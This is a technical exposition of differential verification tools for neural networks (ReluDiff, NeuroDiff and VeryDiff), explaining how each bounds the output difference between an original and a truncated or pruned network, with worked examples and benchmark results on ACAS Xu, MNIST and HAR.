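Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the choice with a network that has two inputs, x₁ in [0, 1.5] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5], and two hidden neurons. The output is the first neuron minus the second. The first neuron is always on, so the gradient of f with respect to x₁ is exactly 1.1, the weight on the connection from x₁. The second neuron is unstable. Its gradient starts at −1, because the output subtracts it, and widens to [−1, 0] at the ReLU. Multiplying by the weight of 0.5 gives a gradient of [−0.5, 0] for x₂.

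Applied to f, ReluVal's rule compares 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65 for x₁ with 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for x₂, so it cuts x₁. But the two networks' gradients for x₁ differ by only 0.1, while for x₂ the gradient of f' minus that of f lies in [−1, 0.5].

| Input | Width | ReluVal's score | Largest gradient difference | Score from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.5 | 1.65 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

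ReluDiff splits the range of x₂. Paulsen and colleagues define the score using the upper bound of the gradient difference, but they subtract in one order in their definition and in the opposite order in their example. This changes the score for x₂ from 1 to 0.5, though x₂ still has the highest score.

The nine-case rule explains why x₂ is the right input to split. The gradients are consistent with a second neuron that receives 0.5x₂ in f and x₂ in f'. This neuron is unstable in both networks, with Δ = 0.5x₂ in [−0.25, 0.25], so the last row of the table gives [−0.25, 0.25] after the ReLU. The true range is [0, 0.25]. Splitting at x₂ = 0 makes the bound exact, because the neuron is then off in both networks on one half and on in both on the other. Splitting x₁ would not tighten the bound, because the neuron it feeds is already on and the formula for its difference is already exact.

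To choose which input to cut, ReluDiff computes the gradient of each network separately and then subtracts the intervals, which its forward pass is designed to avoid. If f and f' were identical, ReluDiff would compute the gradient difference for x₂ as [−0.5, 0] − [−0.5, 0] = [−0.5, 0.5], although the true difference is zero. This imprecision cannot make a proof wrong, because the gradients only guide the choice of cut, but it can waste time by leading the tool to cut an input that has little influence on the difference.

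### Results on 842 problems

Paulsen and colleagues tested the tool on the 49 networks for ACAS Xu, MNIST and HAR. They made each f' by truncating the weights of f from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. Pairing the networks with input regions gave 842 problems, each with a 30-minute time limit. The tolerance ε was 0.05 for ACAS Xu, 1 for MNIST and 0.25 for HAR.

For comparison, they ran ReluVal and DeepPoly on the merged network. They could not include Reluplex, an older constraint solver, because it doesn't support the purely linear hidden layers that the merged network needs. ReluDiff, ReluVal and DeepPoly could each use up to ten threads if the tool supported parallel work. The table gives the number of proofs.

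| Problems | Total | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST 3 × 100, all pixels vary by up to 3 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| MNIST 2 × 512, all pixels vary by up to 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST 4 × 1,024, all pixels vary by up to 3 | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST 3 × 100, three pixels vary freely | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST 2 × 512, three pixels vary freely | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
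| MNIST 4 × 1,024, three pixels vary freely | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| HAR, all inputs vary by up to 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

When only three pixels vary, all three tools prove nearly everything and differ mainly in speed. On the largest network, ReluDiff needed about five minutes for all 100 problems, while DeepPoly needed more than 13 hours and ReluVal more than 25. When every input varies, DeepPoly and ReluVal fail on most problems. They fail on all 100 problems for HAR, a network with a single hidden layer, while ReluDiff proved all of them in 29 seconds.

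In the ACAS Xu experiments, ReluDiff proved the claim for all 42 networks on the input region φ4 in under 50 seconds, while ReluVal took more than six hours and left eight unproved. ReluDiff was faster because it had to cut the region into about a thousand times fewer pieces, even though dividing the total times by the numbers of pieces suggests that it spent roughly twice as long on each one. ReluDiff needed about 66,000 pieces and ReluVal more than 66 million. The average piece was the result of about 14 successive cuts in ReluDiff and about 29 in ReluVal.

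On the largest MNIST network with all pixels varying, cutting helps little, and much depends on the first pass. There, ReluDiff's bounds were nearly 100 times tighter than ReluVal's and about ten times tighter than DeepPoly's. The comparison with DeepPoly is more informative because DeepPoly handles a single unstable ReLU more precisely, using sloped lines where ReluDiff uses plain numbers. ReluDiff still got tighter bounds by tracking the difference.

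That was enough for only 22 proofs. Judging by the total running time, these took about a minute each on average, while the other 78 reached the time limit. Paulsen and Wang built an upgraded ReluDiff as a baseline for NeuroDiff, and it did much better. It bounds the individual networks with Neurify's method instead of ReluVal's. When all pixels varied by up to three grey levels, a single pass gave an average bound of 0.59, well below the required 1. The improvement may come from tighter bounds on n, the tighter upper bound for unstable pairs, or both, but Paulsen and Wang don't separate the two. The 78 failures were due more to the first version of the tool than to a limit of difference bounds.

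### What the proofs cover

A tolerance of 0.05 is fairly generous for ACAS Xu, because a difference of 0.05 in either direction allows a band covering 10% of the range of scores. Paulsen and Wang consider ε = 0.01 much more useful, but at that tolerance the upgraded ReluDiff proved 91 problems, down from 141. Most of the drop was in one input region, φ1, where it proved 44 of 45 problems at 0.05 and 15 at 0.01.

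Each proof also covers only one output, the score of the target class. Suppose f gives an image of a seven a score of 3.0 for "seven" and 2.9 for "one", and f' gives it 3.0 and 4.0. Both networks give "seven" the same score, so the image would pass ReluDiff's check, even though f' classifies it as a one. Proving full ε-equivalence would require a check for each output. Teuber and colleagues found the same restriction in NeuroDiff, which reuses ReluDiff's code, so they had to compare it with their own tool on this narrower property.

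The changes to the weights were also tiny. The usual 16-bit format keeps 11 significant binary digits, so truncation changes a weight by less than 0.1%, unless the weight is extremely small. A weight of 0.5 changes by less than 0.0005. If the neuron feeding it outputs 10, this introduces a difference of less than 0.005. Pruning the same connection would introduce a difference of 5, more than a thousand times as much. Paulsen and colleagues also designed the method for pruned and retrained networks, but these experiments don't include any, and truncation is close to the most favourable case for difference bounds.

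The proofs also don't apply to a network that runs in 16-bit arithmetic. ReluDiff treats the truncated weights as exact real numbers and bounds the result of exact calculations with them. A device that also stores its intermediate results in 16 bits rounds them at every layer. Rounding an output near 10 to the nearest 16-bit number can shift it by about 0.004, which is as large as the differences that the truncated weights produce. ReluDiff's outward rounding doesn't cover this, because it accounts only for the verifier's own rounding errors. Teuber and colleagues therefore left the 16-bit networks out of their evaluation.

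*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives an example in which the omission changes whether a bound holds. The network has two inputs and one hidden layer. When only the weights are reduced to four bits, its output differs from the original network's by at most 0.044 over a small input region. When the inputs and the hidden neurons' outputs are also stored in four bits, the largest difference is 0.067. A tool that considers only the weights could correctly prove a bound of 0.05, but the network on the device would exceed it.

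## NeuroDiff: sloped bounds and extra variables

In five of its nine cases, ReluDiff replaces a formula by plain numbers. The numbers are usually good, and the loss only shows one layer later. The example in which f' has the weights of f rounded to whole numbers, with both inputs in [−2, 2], is small enough to follow from start to finish. Paulsen and Wang give it four hidden neurons, here called A to D:

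| Neuron | In f | In f' |
|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂) | ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) |
| B | ReLU(1.1x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) |
| C | ReLU(2.1A − B) | ReLU(2A − B) |
| D | ReLU(0.9A + 1.1B) | ReLU(A + B) |
| Output | C − D | C − D |

Let a be the difference between A's output in f' and in f, and b the same for B. ReluDiff bounds a by [−0.4, 0.4]. In f', A feeds C with weight 2 and D with weight 1, and the output is C − D. When C and D are both on, a changes the output by 2a − a = a, which is at most 0.4 in magnitude. An analysis that uses only the interval computes 2 · [−0.4, 0.4] − [−0.4, 0.4] = [−1.2, 1.2], which is three times as wide.

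The interval leaves out that a depends on x₁ − x₂, and so could partly cancel against other terms in x₁ and x₂. It also leaves out that C and D receive the same a. NeuroDiff, which Paulsen and Wang built on ReluDiff's code, uses sloped bounds to keep part of the dependence on x₁ − x₂ and extra variables to keep part of the link between C and D.

### A surface between two planes

The quantity to bound at each pair of neurons is

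z = ReLU(n + Δ) − ReLU(n),

which depends on two numbers, n and Δ. Plotted over them, it is a surface made of four flat pieces:

- z = Δ where both neurons are on
- z = 0 where both are off
- z = −n where only the neuron in f is on
- z = n + Δ where only the neuron in f' is on

A linear bound on z is a plane that stays above or below this surface. ReluDiff's numerical bounds are two horizontal planes, one above the surface and one below. NeuroDiff tilts both planes so that they rise with Δ. They stay level in the direction of n, so a side view along the n axis shows everything needed to check them against the surface.

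From there the surface looks like a bow tie, because z always lies between 0 and Δ, whether Δ is positive or negative. Suppose Δ ranges from a negative value p to a positive value q. The upper bound is then a line from 0 at Δ = p to q at Δ = q, and the lower bound is a line from p at Δ = p to 0 at Δ = q. No other pair of straight lines fits more tightly around the whole bow tie. The gap between them averages (q − p)/2, half the gap between horizontal bounds at p and q. The planes don't use the neurons' own ranges, but this loosens the bounds only slightly as long as Δ is small compared with those ranges.

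### Three cases for each bound

During an analysis, NeuroDiff uses two formulas in the inputs, L and U, in place of Δ itself, with L ≤ Δ ≤ U on every input. It derives the upper bound on z from U alone and the lower bound from L alone. In the table, p and q are the smallest and largest values that the formula used for each bound takes over the region.

| Values of the formula | Upper bound on z, from U | Lower bound on z, from L |
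|---|---|---|
| never negative | U | 0 |
| never positive | 0 | L |
| either sign | (U − p) · q/(q − p) | (L − q) · (−p)/(q − p) |

All three upper bounds follow from the same argument. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so z is at most 0 when Δ ≤ 0. It also never widens the gap between them, so z is at most Δ when Δ > 0. Together these give z ≤ max(0, Δ) ≤ max(0, U) on any input. If U never changes sign, max(0, U) is either U or 0, which gives the first two rows. If U can have either sign, max(0, U) is ReLU(U), and the last row bounds it with the sloped line that single-network verifiers draw over a ReLU, applied to the difference instead of a neuron's value. The lower bounds follow by exchanging the two networks, which flips the signs of both z and Δ.

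Drawing the line over the difference makes the error much smaller. For neuron A, the two lines around the single ReLU are 3.8 apart in f and 4 apart in f'. The difference entering A is 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which lies in [−0.4, 0.4], so the slope is 0.4/0.8 = 1/2 and the planes are

0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ − 0.2 ≤ a ≤ 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 0.2,

only 0.4 apart. (Where Paulsen and Wang derive the upper plane, they print 0.5 instead of 0.05, but their later steps use the correct coefficient.) Concretizing these planes at once would give [−0.4, 0.4], exactly ReluDiff's interval. The gain comes entirely from carrying the formulas into the next layer.

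The proof uses only two properties of the ReLU, that it never decreases and that its slope never exceeds 1. The sigmoid and tanh functions have both properties, so the same planes are valid for them, although Paulsen and Wang leave other activation functions to future work. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) gives sloped difference bounds for a harder case, where one network uses an activation function with bounded slope and the other uses a polynomial that approximates it.

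### When one neuron is always on

The general bounds hold for any pair of neurons, but they can be tightened if one of the two is always on. ReluDiff's identities then apply, so z is max(−n, Δ) if the neuron in f is always on, and min(n', Δ) if the neuron in f' is always on.

A maximum is at least as large as each of its arguments. So when the neuron in f is always on, z ≥ Δ, and L remains a valid lower bound whatever its sign. Similarly, U remains a valid upper bound when the neuron in f' is always on.

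The opposite bound improves too. Suppose the neuron in f is always on and its smallest value is m. Then z never exceeds the larger of −m and U, so the sloped line can start at height −m instead of 0:

z ≤ (U − p) · (q + m)/(q − p) − m,

provided that −m lies between p and q. Take n in [1, 10] and Δ in [−2, 0.5], with Δ itself as the formula. The general rule gives the ceiling 0.2Δ + 0.4, and the special rule gives 0.6Δ + 0.2. They agree at Δ = 0.5, but at Δ = −2 the first allows z to be as high as 0 and the second only −1, which is the true maximum there.

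For the mirror image, where the neuron in f' is always on and its smallest value m' lies between p and q, the floor can end at height m' instead of 0:

z ≥ (L − q) · (m' − p)/(q − p) + m'.

The slope that Paulsen and Wang print for this last line is a slip, and their own lemma gives the one shown here.

### From the planes to the output

With the planes for A in hand, the rest of the example is substitution. The difference entering B is −0.1x₁, so b lies between −0.05x₁ − 0.1 and −0.05x₁ + 0.1. The identity for changed weights gives the differences that enter the second layer:

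- entering C: 2a − b − 0.1A
- entering D: a + b + 0.1A − 0.1B

Here A and B are the neurons' values in f, for which NeuroDiff uses Neurify's sloped lines. Substituting everything gives

- entering C: between 0.055x₁ − 0.005x₂ − 0.88 and 0.055x₁ − 0.005x₂ + 0.5
- entering D: between 0.04x₁ − 0.195x₂ − 0.51 and 0.04x₁ − 0.195x₂ + 0.68

Over the region, both upper formulas are always positive and both lower formulas are always negative. All four therefore pass through the ReLUs unchanged under the table's rules, even though the tool classifies C and D as unstable in both networks. Subtracting D's bounds from C's bounds the output difference between 0.015x₁ + 0.19x₂ − 1.56 and 0.015x₁ + 0.19x₂ + 1.01. Over the region, this difference lies in [−1.97, 1.42]. ReluDiff computes [−3.11, 2.56], even when it uses the same lines for A and B.

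### A variable for the difference at a neuron

The planes for A leave an uncertainty of 0.2 in each direction. The calculation above counts this uncertainty twice in C and once in D, which extends the output range by 0.6 at each end. But C and D receive the same a, so any error in a affects both, and most of its effect should cancel when the output subtracts one from the other.

To allow this, NeuroDiff can add a new variable, x₃ = a, and treat it as a third input bounded by the two planes. The second-layer formulas then contain 2x₃ at C and x₃ at D. If the ReLUs passed these terms unchanged, they would combine to a single x₃ at the output, and A's uncertainty would add 0.2 instead of 0.6.

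The actual gain is smaller, because keeping x₃ in the formulas widens their ranges. Before, the upper formula for C assumed the highest possible a and stayed between 0.38 and 0.62. With x₃ in it, the formula also covers low values of a, so it ranges from −0.42 to 0.62. Because it now changes sign, the ReLU requires a sloped line, which multiplies the x₃ term by about 0.6. The other three formulas also change sign but get different factors, so the x₃ terms cancel only partly, leaving about 0.46x₃ in the upper bound on the output and 1.06x₃ in the lower bound. Substituting the planes for x₃ gives a final range of [−1.65, 1.18].

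| Method | Range of the output difference | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds from Neurify | [−21.83, 21.12] | 42.95 |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] | 5.67 |
| Sloped planes | [−1.97, 1.42] | 3.39 |
| Sloped planes and x₃ | [−1.65, 1.18] | 2.83 |
| True range | [−1.07, 0.62] | 1.69 |

### Which neurons get a variable

Adding a variable for every unstable neuron would make NeuroDiff too slow. It spends most of its time multiplying weight matrices by the coefficients of its formulas, and each variable adds another coefficient. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so a formula has six numbers, including the constant, and adding 50 variables would raise that to 56.

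Adding a second variable can also remove the benefit of the first. Suppose the tool introduced x₄ for the difference at C. The limits of x₄ would contain x₃, so concretizing a formula with x₄ would take two rounds of substitution, and variables in deeper layers would take more. The tool would have to repeat these substitutions for every piece of the input region. NeuroDiff avoids this by replacing x₃ with its own limits as soon as it defines x₄. But in this example, C would then no longer pass on an x₃ term, so the x₃ term that arrives through D would not cancel.

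Paulsen and Wang therefore favour early layers, where an error has the most layers ahead of it in which to grow. NeuroDiff gives variables to the earliest N unstable neurons, where

N = N₁ + N₂/2 + N₃/3 + … + N_L/L

and N_k is the number of unstable neurons in layer k of L. With 40, 60 and 90 unstable neurons in three layers, N is 40 + 30 + 30 = 100, which is enough for all of the first two layers and none of the third. The weights 1/k are a rule of thumb. Paulsen and Wang justify them by experience and don't compare them with other choices.

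### Results against ReluDiff+

Paulsen and Wang compare NeuroDiff with the upgraded ReluDiff, which they call ReluDiff+, so both tools use Neurify's bounds for the individual networks. They test both on the same 49 networks, again with weights truncated to 16 bits, and allow 30 minutes and up to 12 threads per problem. NeuroDiff returns only "verified" or "undetermined", since it doesn't search for counterexamples.

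On ACAS Xu with ε = 0.05, ReluDiff+ already proved 141 problems, which left little room for improvement, and NeuroDiff proved 143. With ε = 0.01, the gap is large. Paulsen and Wang report that NeuroDiff proved 53 more problems out of 142, but the rows of their table add up to 138 proofs for NeuroDiff and 91 for ReluDiff+ out of 143, a gain of 47. More than half of that gain comes from one input region, φ1, where NeuroDiff proved 41 problems and ReluDiff+ proved 15.

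On φ4, NeuroDiff took 3.8 seconds for all 42 networks and ReluDiff+ took 9,115 seconds, about 2,400 times as long. This ratio mostly reflects the five problems on which ReluDiff+ ran into the time limit, which account for 9,000 of those seconds. It proved the other 37 in about 115 seconds. On some easy problems NeuroDiff was slightly slower, because the extra variables added computation time and brought no benefit.

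Paulsen and Wang made the earlier pixel test harder for the MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons. They let 15 to 27 randomly chosen pixels take any value, up from three, and kept ε at 1. Each row covers 100 images.

| Free pixels | Proved by NeuroDiff | Proved by ReluDiff+ | Time, NeuroDiff | Time, ReluDiff+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 100 | 4 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 18 | 100 | 88 | 9 minutes | 9.6 hours |
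| 21 | 100 | 30 | 17 minutes | 40 hours |
| 24 | 99 | 1 | 2.2 hours | 50 hours |
| 27 | 83 | 0 | 14 hours | 50 hours |

In total time, NeuroDiff's lead over ReluDiff+ peaks at a factor of 145 with 21 pixels, then drops to 3.6 with 27 because of the time limit. With 27 pixels, ReluDiff+ ran for the full half hour on every image and proved nothing, so its total could not rise further.

In the other MNIST test, every pixel may change by up to a fixed number of grey levels. ReluDiff+ begins to have difficulty at 4 levels, while NeuroDiff can handle up to 6. Paulsen and Wang point out that the larger region has 138 orders of magnitude more volume. This is correct, since 1.5⁷⁸⁴ is about 10¹³⁸, but the progress is better described as a 50% increase in the change allowed per pixel. The volume ratio is so large mainly because each image has 784 pixels. Raising the limit by just 1% would already multiply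 the volume by about 2,400. Even the larger region contains only about one part in 10¹⁰⁴¹ of the space of all possible images.

### Why the planes and the variables need each other

Paulsen and Wang also tested the planes and the variables separately on this network. The table gives the average ε that each version could prove in a single pass, without splitting the input region, so smaller numbers are better.

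| Change allowed per pixel | ReluDiff+ | Planes only | Variables only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 2.29 | 1.47 | 2.19 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 3.02 | 1.92 | 2.96 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 3.80 | 2.39 | 3.77 | 1.30 |

The average bound first exceeds the required ε of 1 at 4 grey levels for ReluDiff+ and at 7 for NeuroDiff, which is also where each tool starts to have trouble with the proofs. In every row, the full NeuroDiff's bounds are a little under three times as tight as those of ReluDiff+, a more typical figure than the "up to five times" in the paper's summary.

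At 8 grey levels, the variables alone reduce the average only from 3.80 to 3.77, but adding them to the planes reduces it from 2.39 to 1.30. This is because a variable can cancel only if it is still present when two formulas containing it are combined. Without the planes, the next unstable neuron replaces its whole formula with numbers, which removes the variable. In the small example, C and D are both unstable, so using x₃ without the planes would give ReluDiff's [−3.11, 2.56] again. At 3 grey levels, more of the MNIST network is stable, so more formulas pass through it and the variables help by themselves. Paulsen and Wang confirmed this by inspecting individual runs.

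The planes let a formula pass through an unstable neuron scaled down but with its variables intact. They also leave a gap at each such neuron. Without the extra variables, later layers add these gaps up as if they were unrelated. Adding them means gaps from the same neuron can partly cancel several layers later.

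## VeryDiff: difference bounds with shared variables

To save time, NeuroDiff gives variables only to the earliest unstable neurons. VeryDiff, Teuber and colleagues' tool, gives one to every unstable neuron in both networks. All its variables range from −1 to 1, so it can turn any formula into a range in a single step, however deep in the network the formula arises.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set of points described by a centre plus a weighted sum of such variables. The small network from the self-equality test is enough to show how one works. It has two inputs between 0 and 1:

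h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

Each input becomes a centre plus a variable, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. The two hidden neurons then receive

1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂.

The range of such a formula is its constant plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, which gives [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. The formulas also show which pairs of values can occur together. The first neuron receives 2 only if e₁ and e₂ are both 1, and then the second receives 0. The possible pairs form a diamond that fills half of the rectangle given by the two ranges.

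Weights and biases only multiply and add, so a zonotope passes through them exactly. At an unstable ReLU, the analysis uses the line halfway between the two parallel lines around the graph, plus a new variable for the position between them:

h₂ = 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃

The output is then 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which lies in [0, 2.5]. The true range is [0, 2], and plain intervals give [0, 3].

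A zonotope needs only one formula for each neuron, while symbolic bounds need two. Formulas computed from h₂ also share its error variable e₃, so the error can cancel in later layers. For example, if two always-on neurons in the next layer compute h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, and the output adds them, e₃ cancels and the result is exactly 2h₁. However, a zonotope requires both lines around a ReLU to have the same slope, so it can't use DeepPoly's flat lower line.

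### Three zonotopes with the same variables

VeryDiff carries three zonotopes through the layers in step, one for the values n in f, one for the values n' in f' and one for the difference Δ. Their formulas draw on four groups of variables:

- one variable for each input, which all three zonotopes share
- one for each unstable neuron in f, shared by the zonotopes for n and Δ
- one for each unstable neuron in f', shared by the zonotopes for n' and Δ
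- extra error variables that appear only in the zonotope for Δ

This can make the formulas long. For an MNIST network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, a formula for Δ has up to 784 + 3 · 200 = 1,384 coefficients. But the formulas for a whole layer form one matrix, so passing them through the weights is an ordinary matrix multiplication. VeryDiff also drops the variable of any input that cannot change. If only 15 pixels vary, it drops 769 of the 784 input variables.

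Both networks receive the same input, so the third zonotope starts at zero. For weights and biases, VeryDiff uses the second version of the exact identity:

new Δ = WΔ + (W' − W)n' + (b' − b)

It substitutes the formulas for Δ and n' and collects the terms that contain the same variable. A chain of two neurons shows why the variables must be shared. Let x = 2 + e₁, so that x lies in [1, 3]. The first neuron multiplies by 2.1 in f and by 2 in f', and the second multiplies by 1 in f and by 1.1 in f'. All values are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. After the first neuron, n' = 4 + 2e₁ and Δ = −0.2 − 0.1e₁. After the second, the difference is

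Δ + 0.1n' = 0.2 + 0.1e₁,

which gives the exact range, [0.1, 0.3]. If the zonotope for Δ had a variable of its own in place of e₁, the two terms could not offset each other, and the range would be [−0.1, 0.5], three times as wide.

Athavale and colleagues go further, writing that without shared variables, the bound on the difference would be no tighter than subtracting the first two zonotopes. That overstates the loss in this example, where subtracting the two networks' ranges gives [−4.1, 4.5]. Their warning applies better to proofs that need all three zonotopes together. By definition, a pair of values n and n' is possible only if one setting of the variables produces n, n' and Δ at once, and without shared variables that condition rules out far fewer pairs.

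Sharing the input variables is not enough by itself. If a tool only subtracted the formula for n from the formula for n', the error variables of f and f' would both remain, as in the self-equality test. Teuber and colleagues use this subtraction as a baseline for VeryDiff, which does better because it has a separate rule for how a pair of ReLUs changes Δ.

### The rule for a pair of ReLUs

The difference needs no new error term in six of the nine combinations of on, off and unstable. In four of these, both neurons are stable, and the difference is 0, n', −n or Δ, as in ReluDiff. In the other two, one neuron is off and the other is unstable, so the difference is the unstable neuron's output, with a minus sign if that neuron is in f. VeryDiff copies the formula for this output, including the error variable, from the unstable neuron's own zonotope, whereas ReluDiff uses plain numbers.

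Three cases remain. If the neuron in f is always on and the one in f' is unstable, one can write ReLU(n') as n' + max(0, −n'), because the ReLU adds back whatever lies below zero. Subtracting n gives

ReLU(n') − n = Δ + max(0, −n').

Only the last term is nonlinear, so VeryDiff bounds just that term between its two parallel lines. In the mirror case, the difference is Δ − max(0, −n). If both neurons are unstable, VeryDiff bounds the bow tie from the previous section between two parallel lines. In the table, [l, u], [l', u'] and [p, q] are the ranges of n, n' and Δ before the ReLU, and d is the new variable. The signs differ from those in the paper because the paper subtracts f' from f.

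| Neuron in f | Neuron in f' | Difference after the ReLU | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | unstable | Δ − k'n' + r' + r'd | k' = −l'/(u' − l'), r' = k'u'/2 |
| unstable | on | Δ + kn − r + rd | k = −l/(u − l), r = ku/2 |
| unstable | unstable | sΔ − s · max(0, q) + t + td | s = −p/(q − p), limited to [0, 1]; t = max(−p, q)/2 |

All three errors tend to be small when the networks are close. In the first two rows, the unstable neuron can cross zero only slightly because its partner never does. This keeps l' or l close to zero, and the error with it. In the last row, the error depends only on the range of Δ, not on the size of the neurons' own values.

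At neuron A in the NeuroDiff example, where Δ lies in [−0.4, 0.4], the last row gives 0.5Δ + 0.2d, whose upper and lower bounds are NeuroDiff's two planes. The tools differ when the range of Δ is not symmetric around zero. For Δ in [−0.1, 0.4], NeuroDiff's planes are 0.25 apart on average, while VeryDiff's parallel lines are 0.4 apart everywhere.

VeryDiff's range right after a ReLU can be wider than ReluDiff's. For example, when n and Δ vary independently over [1, 10] and [−2, 0.5], ReluDiff gets the exact range, [−2, 0.5], while the first row of the table gives [−2.70, 1.28]. As with NeuroDiff's planes, the benefit comes in later layers, if terms cancel there.

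### Three small tests

For two identical copies of the network with h₁ and h₂, Δ is still zero at the ReLU inputs. This makes p and q zero at the unstable neuron h₂, so the error t is also zero. The resulting bound on the output difference is [0, 0], whereas Athavale and colleagues get [−1, 1] by subtracting the two zonotopes.

Now let f' be a copy of f with one changed weight, so that its second neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − 0.9x₂). Before the ReLU, the difference is 0.1x₂, which lies in [0, 0.1]. VeryDiff's rule also gives [0, 0.1] after the ReLU, which is the true range of the output difference. Subtracting the two zonotopes gives [−0.50, 0.53], about ten times as wide, because the error variables of the two networks do not cancel.

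The rule's result depends on the direction of the change. If the weight moves from −1 to −1.1 instead, Δ lies in [−0.1, 0]. The slope s is then 1 instead of 0, and the computed range after the ReLU is [−0.1, 0.1], although the true range is about [−0.09, 0].

On the four-neuron example with rounded weights, VeryDiff's rules bound the output difference by [−1.95, 1.75], which is clearly tighter than ReluDiff's [−3.11, 2.56] but slightly looser than NeuroDiff's [−1.65, 1.18]. More than half of the width comes from the new error terms at C and D, the two neurons in the last hidden layer, where no later layer can cancel them. One small network is weak evidence about large ones, but it does show that VeryDiff's bounds are not always tighter than NeuroDiff's on a single pass. Teuber and colleagues attribute the tool's speed to the combination of zonotopes, its method for choosing which inputs to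 cut, and the removal of unused variables.

### Cutting the input region

If the bounds are too loose, VeryDiff halves the range of one input and analyzes both halves. Halving an input's range can tighten the bounds directly, by shrinking the term that contains its variable, or indirectly, by making unstable neurons stable. The direct effect is easy to read from the coefficients, but the indirect effect is hidden because an error variable such as e₃ does not show which inputs made its neuron unstable.

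VeryDiff therefore stores, for each error variable, how strongly each input influenced the neuron that introduced it. In the example, the output of f is 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, and e₃ comes from a neuron that received 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂. The influence of x₁ is 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.875, and that of x₂ is 0.25 + 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.375. For each input, VeryDiff adds up its influence on all outputs of both networks and multiplies the sum by the width of the input's range. It then cuts the range of the input with the highest result.

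This score measures influence on the two networks, not on their difference. In the test with the weight of −0.9, the score for x₁ is more than twice the score for x₂, although the bound on the difference depends only on x₂. ReluDiff's smear value was meant to avoid this problem. In preliminary experiments, Teuber and colleagues found that their score worked better than simpler ones, and they leave a closer study to future work.

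VeryDiff is not claimed to be complete, because it splits boxes only along the input axes. h₂ stays unstable in the boxes on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, however small they become. With difference bounds, the remaining error is proportional to Δ, so it is less harmful, but it never fully disappears.

VeryDiff also looks for counterexamples in each box. It runs both networks on the centre of the box and on the inputs where, according to the zonotope, the violation should be largest.

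### Results on pruned and retrained networks

Teuber and colleagues tested ε-equivalence mainly on pruned networks from VeriPrune, an earlier pruning study. VeriPrune had removed 5 to 30% of the neurons from the ACAS Xu networks, for which the tolerance was 0.05. It had removed 5% of the neurons from the MNIST network, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the tolerance there was 1. The MNIST input regions either let every pixel change by 3 to 6 grey levels or let 15 to 24 pixels take any value. Pruned networks are a harder test than the networks with truncated weights in the ReluDiff and NeuroDiff experiments.

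The comparison included two older equivalence checkers. NNEquiv follows sets of inputs through the network and splits them where a neuron switches, and MILPEquiv turns the question into an optimization problem with whole-number variables. The general verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, ran on a merged network. Each tool had two minutes per question and one processor thread. The researchers removed questions for which the centre of the region was a counterexample.

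| Tool | ACAS Xu, proofs | ACAS Xu, counterexamples | MNIST, proofs | MNIST, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |
| Questions | 306 | 306 | 701 | 701 |

VeryDiff left only 3 of the ACAS Xu questions undecided, but 287 of the MNIST questions. MILPEquiv ran out of time so often on MNIST that its results cover only the first 400 questions, of which it decided 35.

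On the questions that both tools settled, VeryDiff's median speedup over α,β-CROWN was 15x on ACAS Xu and 517x on MNIST. Teuber and colleagues warn that the MNIST figure may be exaggerated, because there they ran α,β-CROWN in a configuration that spends 80% of its time tightening the bounds of individual neurons, which can make it slow even on easy questions. They consider the numbers of proofs accurate.

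α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on MNIST, and the researchers suspect that its adversarial attacks are the reason. Early in each run, it actively searches for inputs that violate the property. VeryDiff tests only a few points per box. The centre of the first box can never succeed, since the researchers had removed those questions, and with 784 inputs, a few cuts hardly move the centre. On ACAS Xu, with five inputs, the boxes shrink quickly and VeryDiff's simple search keeps up. On MNIST it left undecided at least 48 questions for which α,β-CROWN found a counterexample. The two tools complement each other here. Together they settle at least 462 of the 701 questions, compared with 414 for VeryDiff alone.

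Retraining makes the task much harder. Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from MNIST networks and then trained the networks further, which can change every remaining weight. The smallest network's accuracy fell only from 96.54% to 96.45% with half its weights removed. But of the 3,200 questions about the retrained networks, VeryDiff proved 484 and refuted 310, leaving about three-quarters undecided.

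According to Teuber and colleagues, no equivalence checker available at the time, including their own, came with a principled argument that rounding errors cannot invalidate its results. They also found a more ordinary kind of error in their tests. Marabou reported a false counterexample in 13 cases where every other tool proved equivalence.

### The comparison with NeuroDiff

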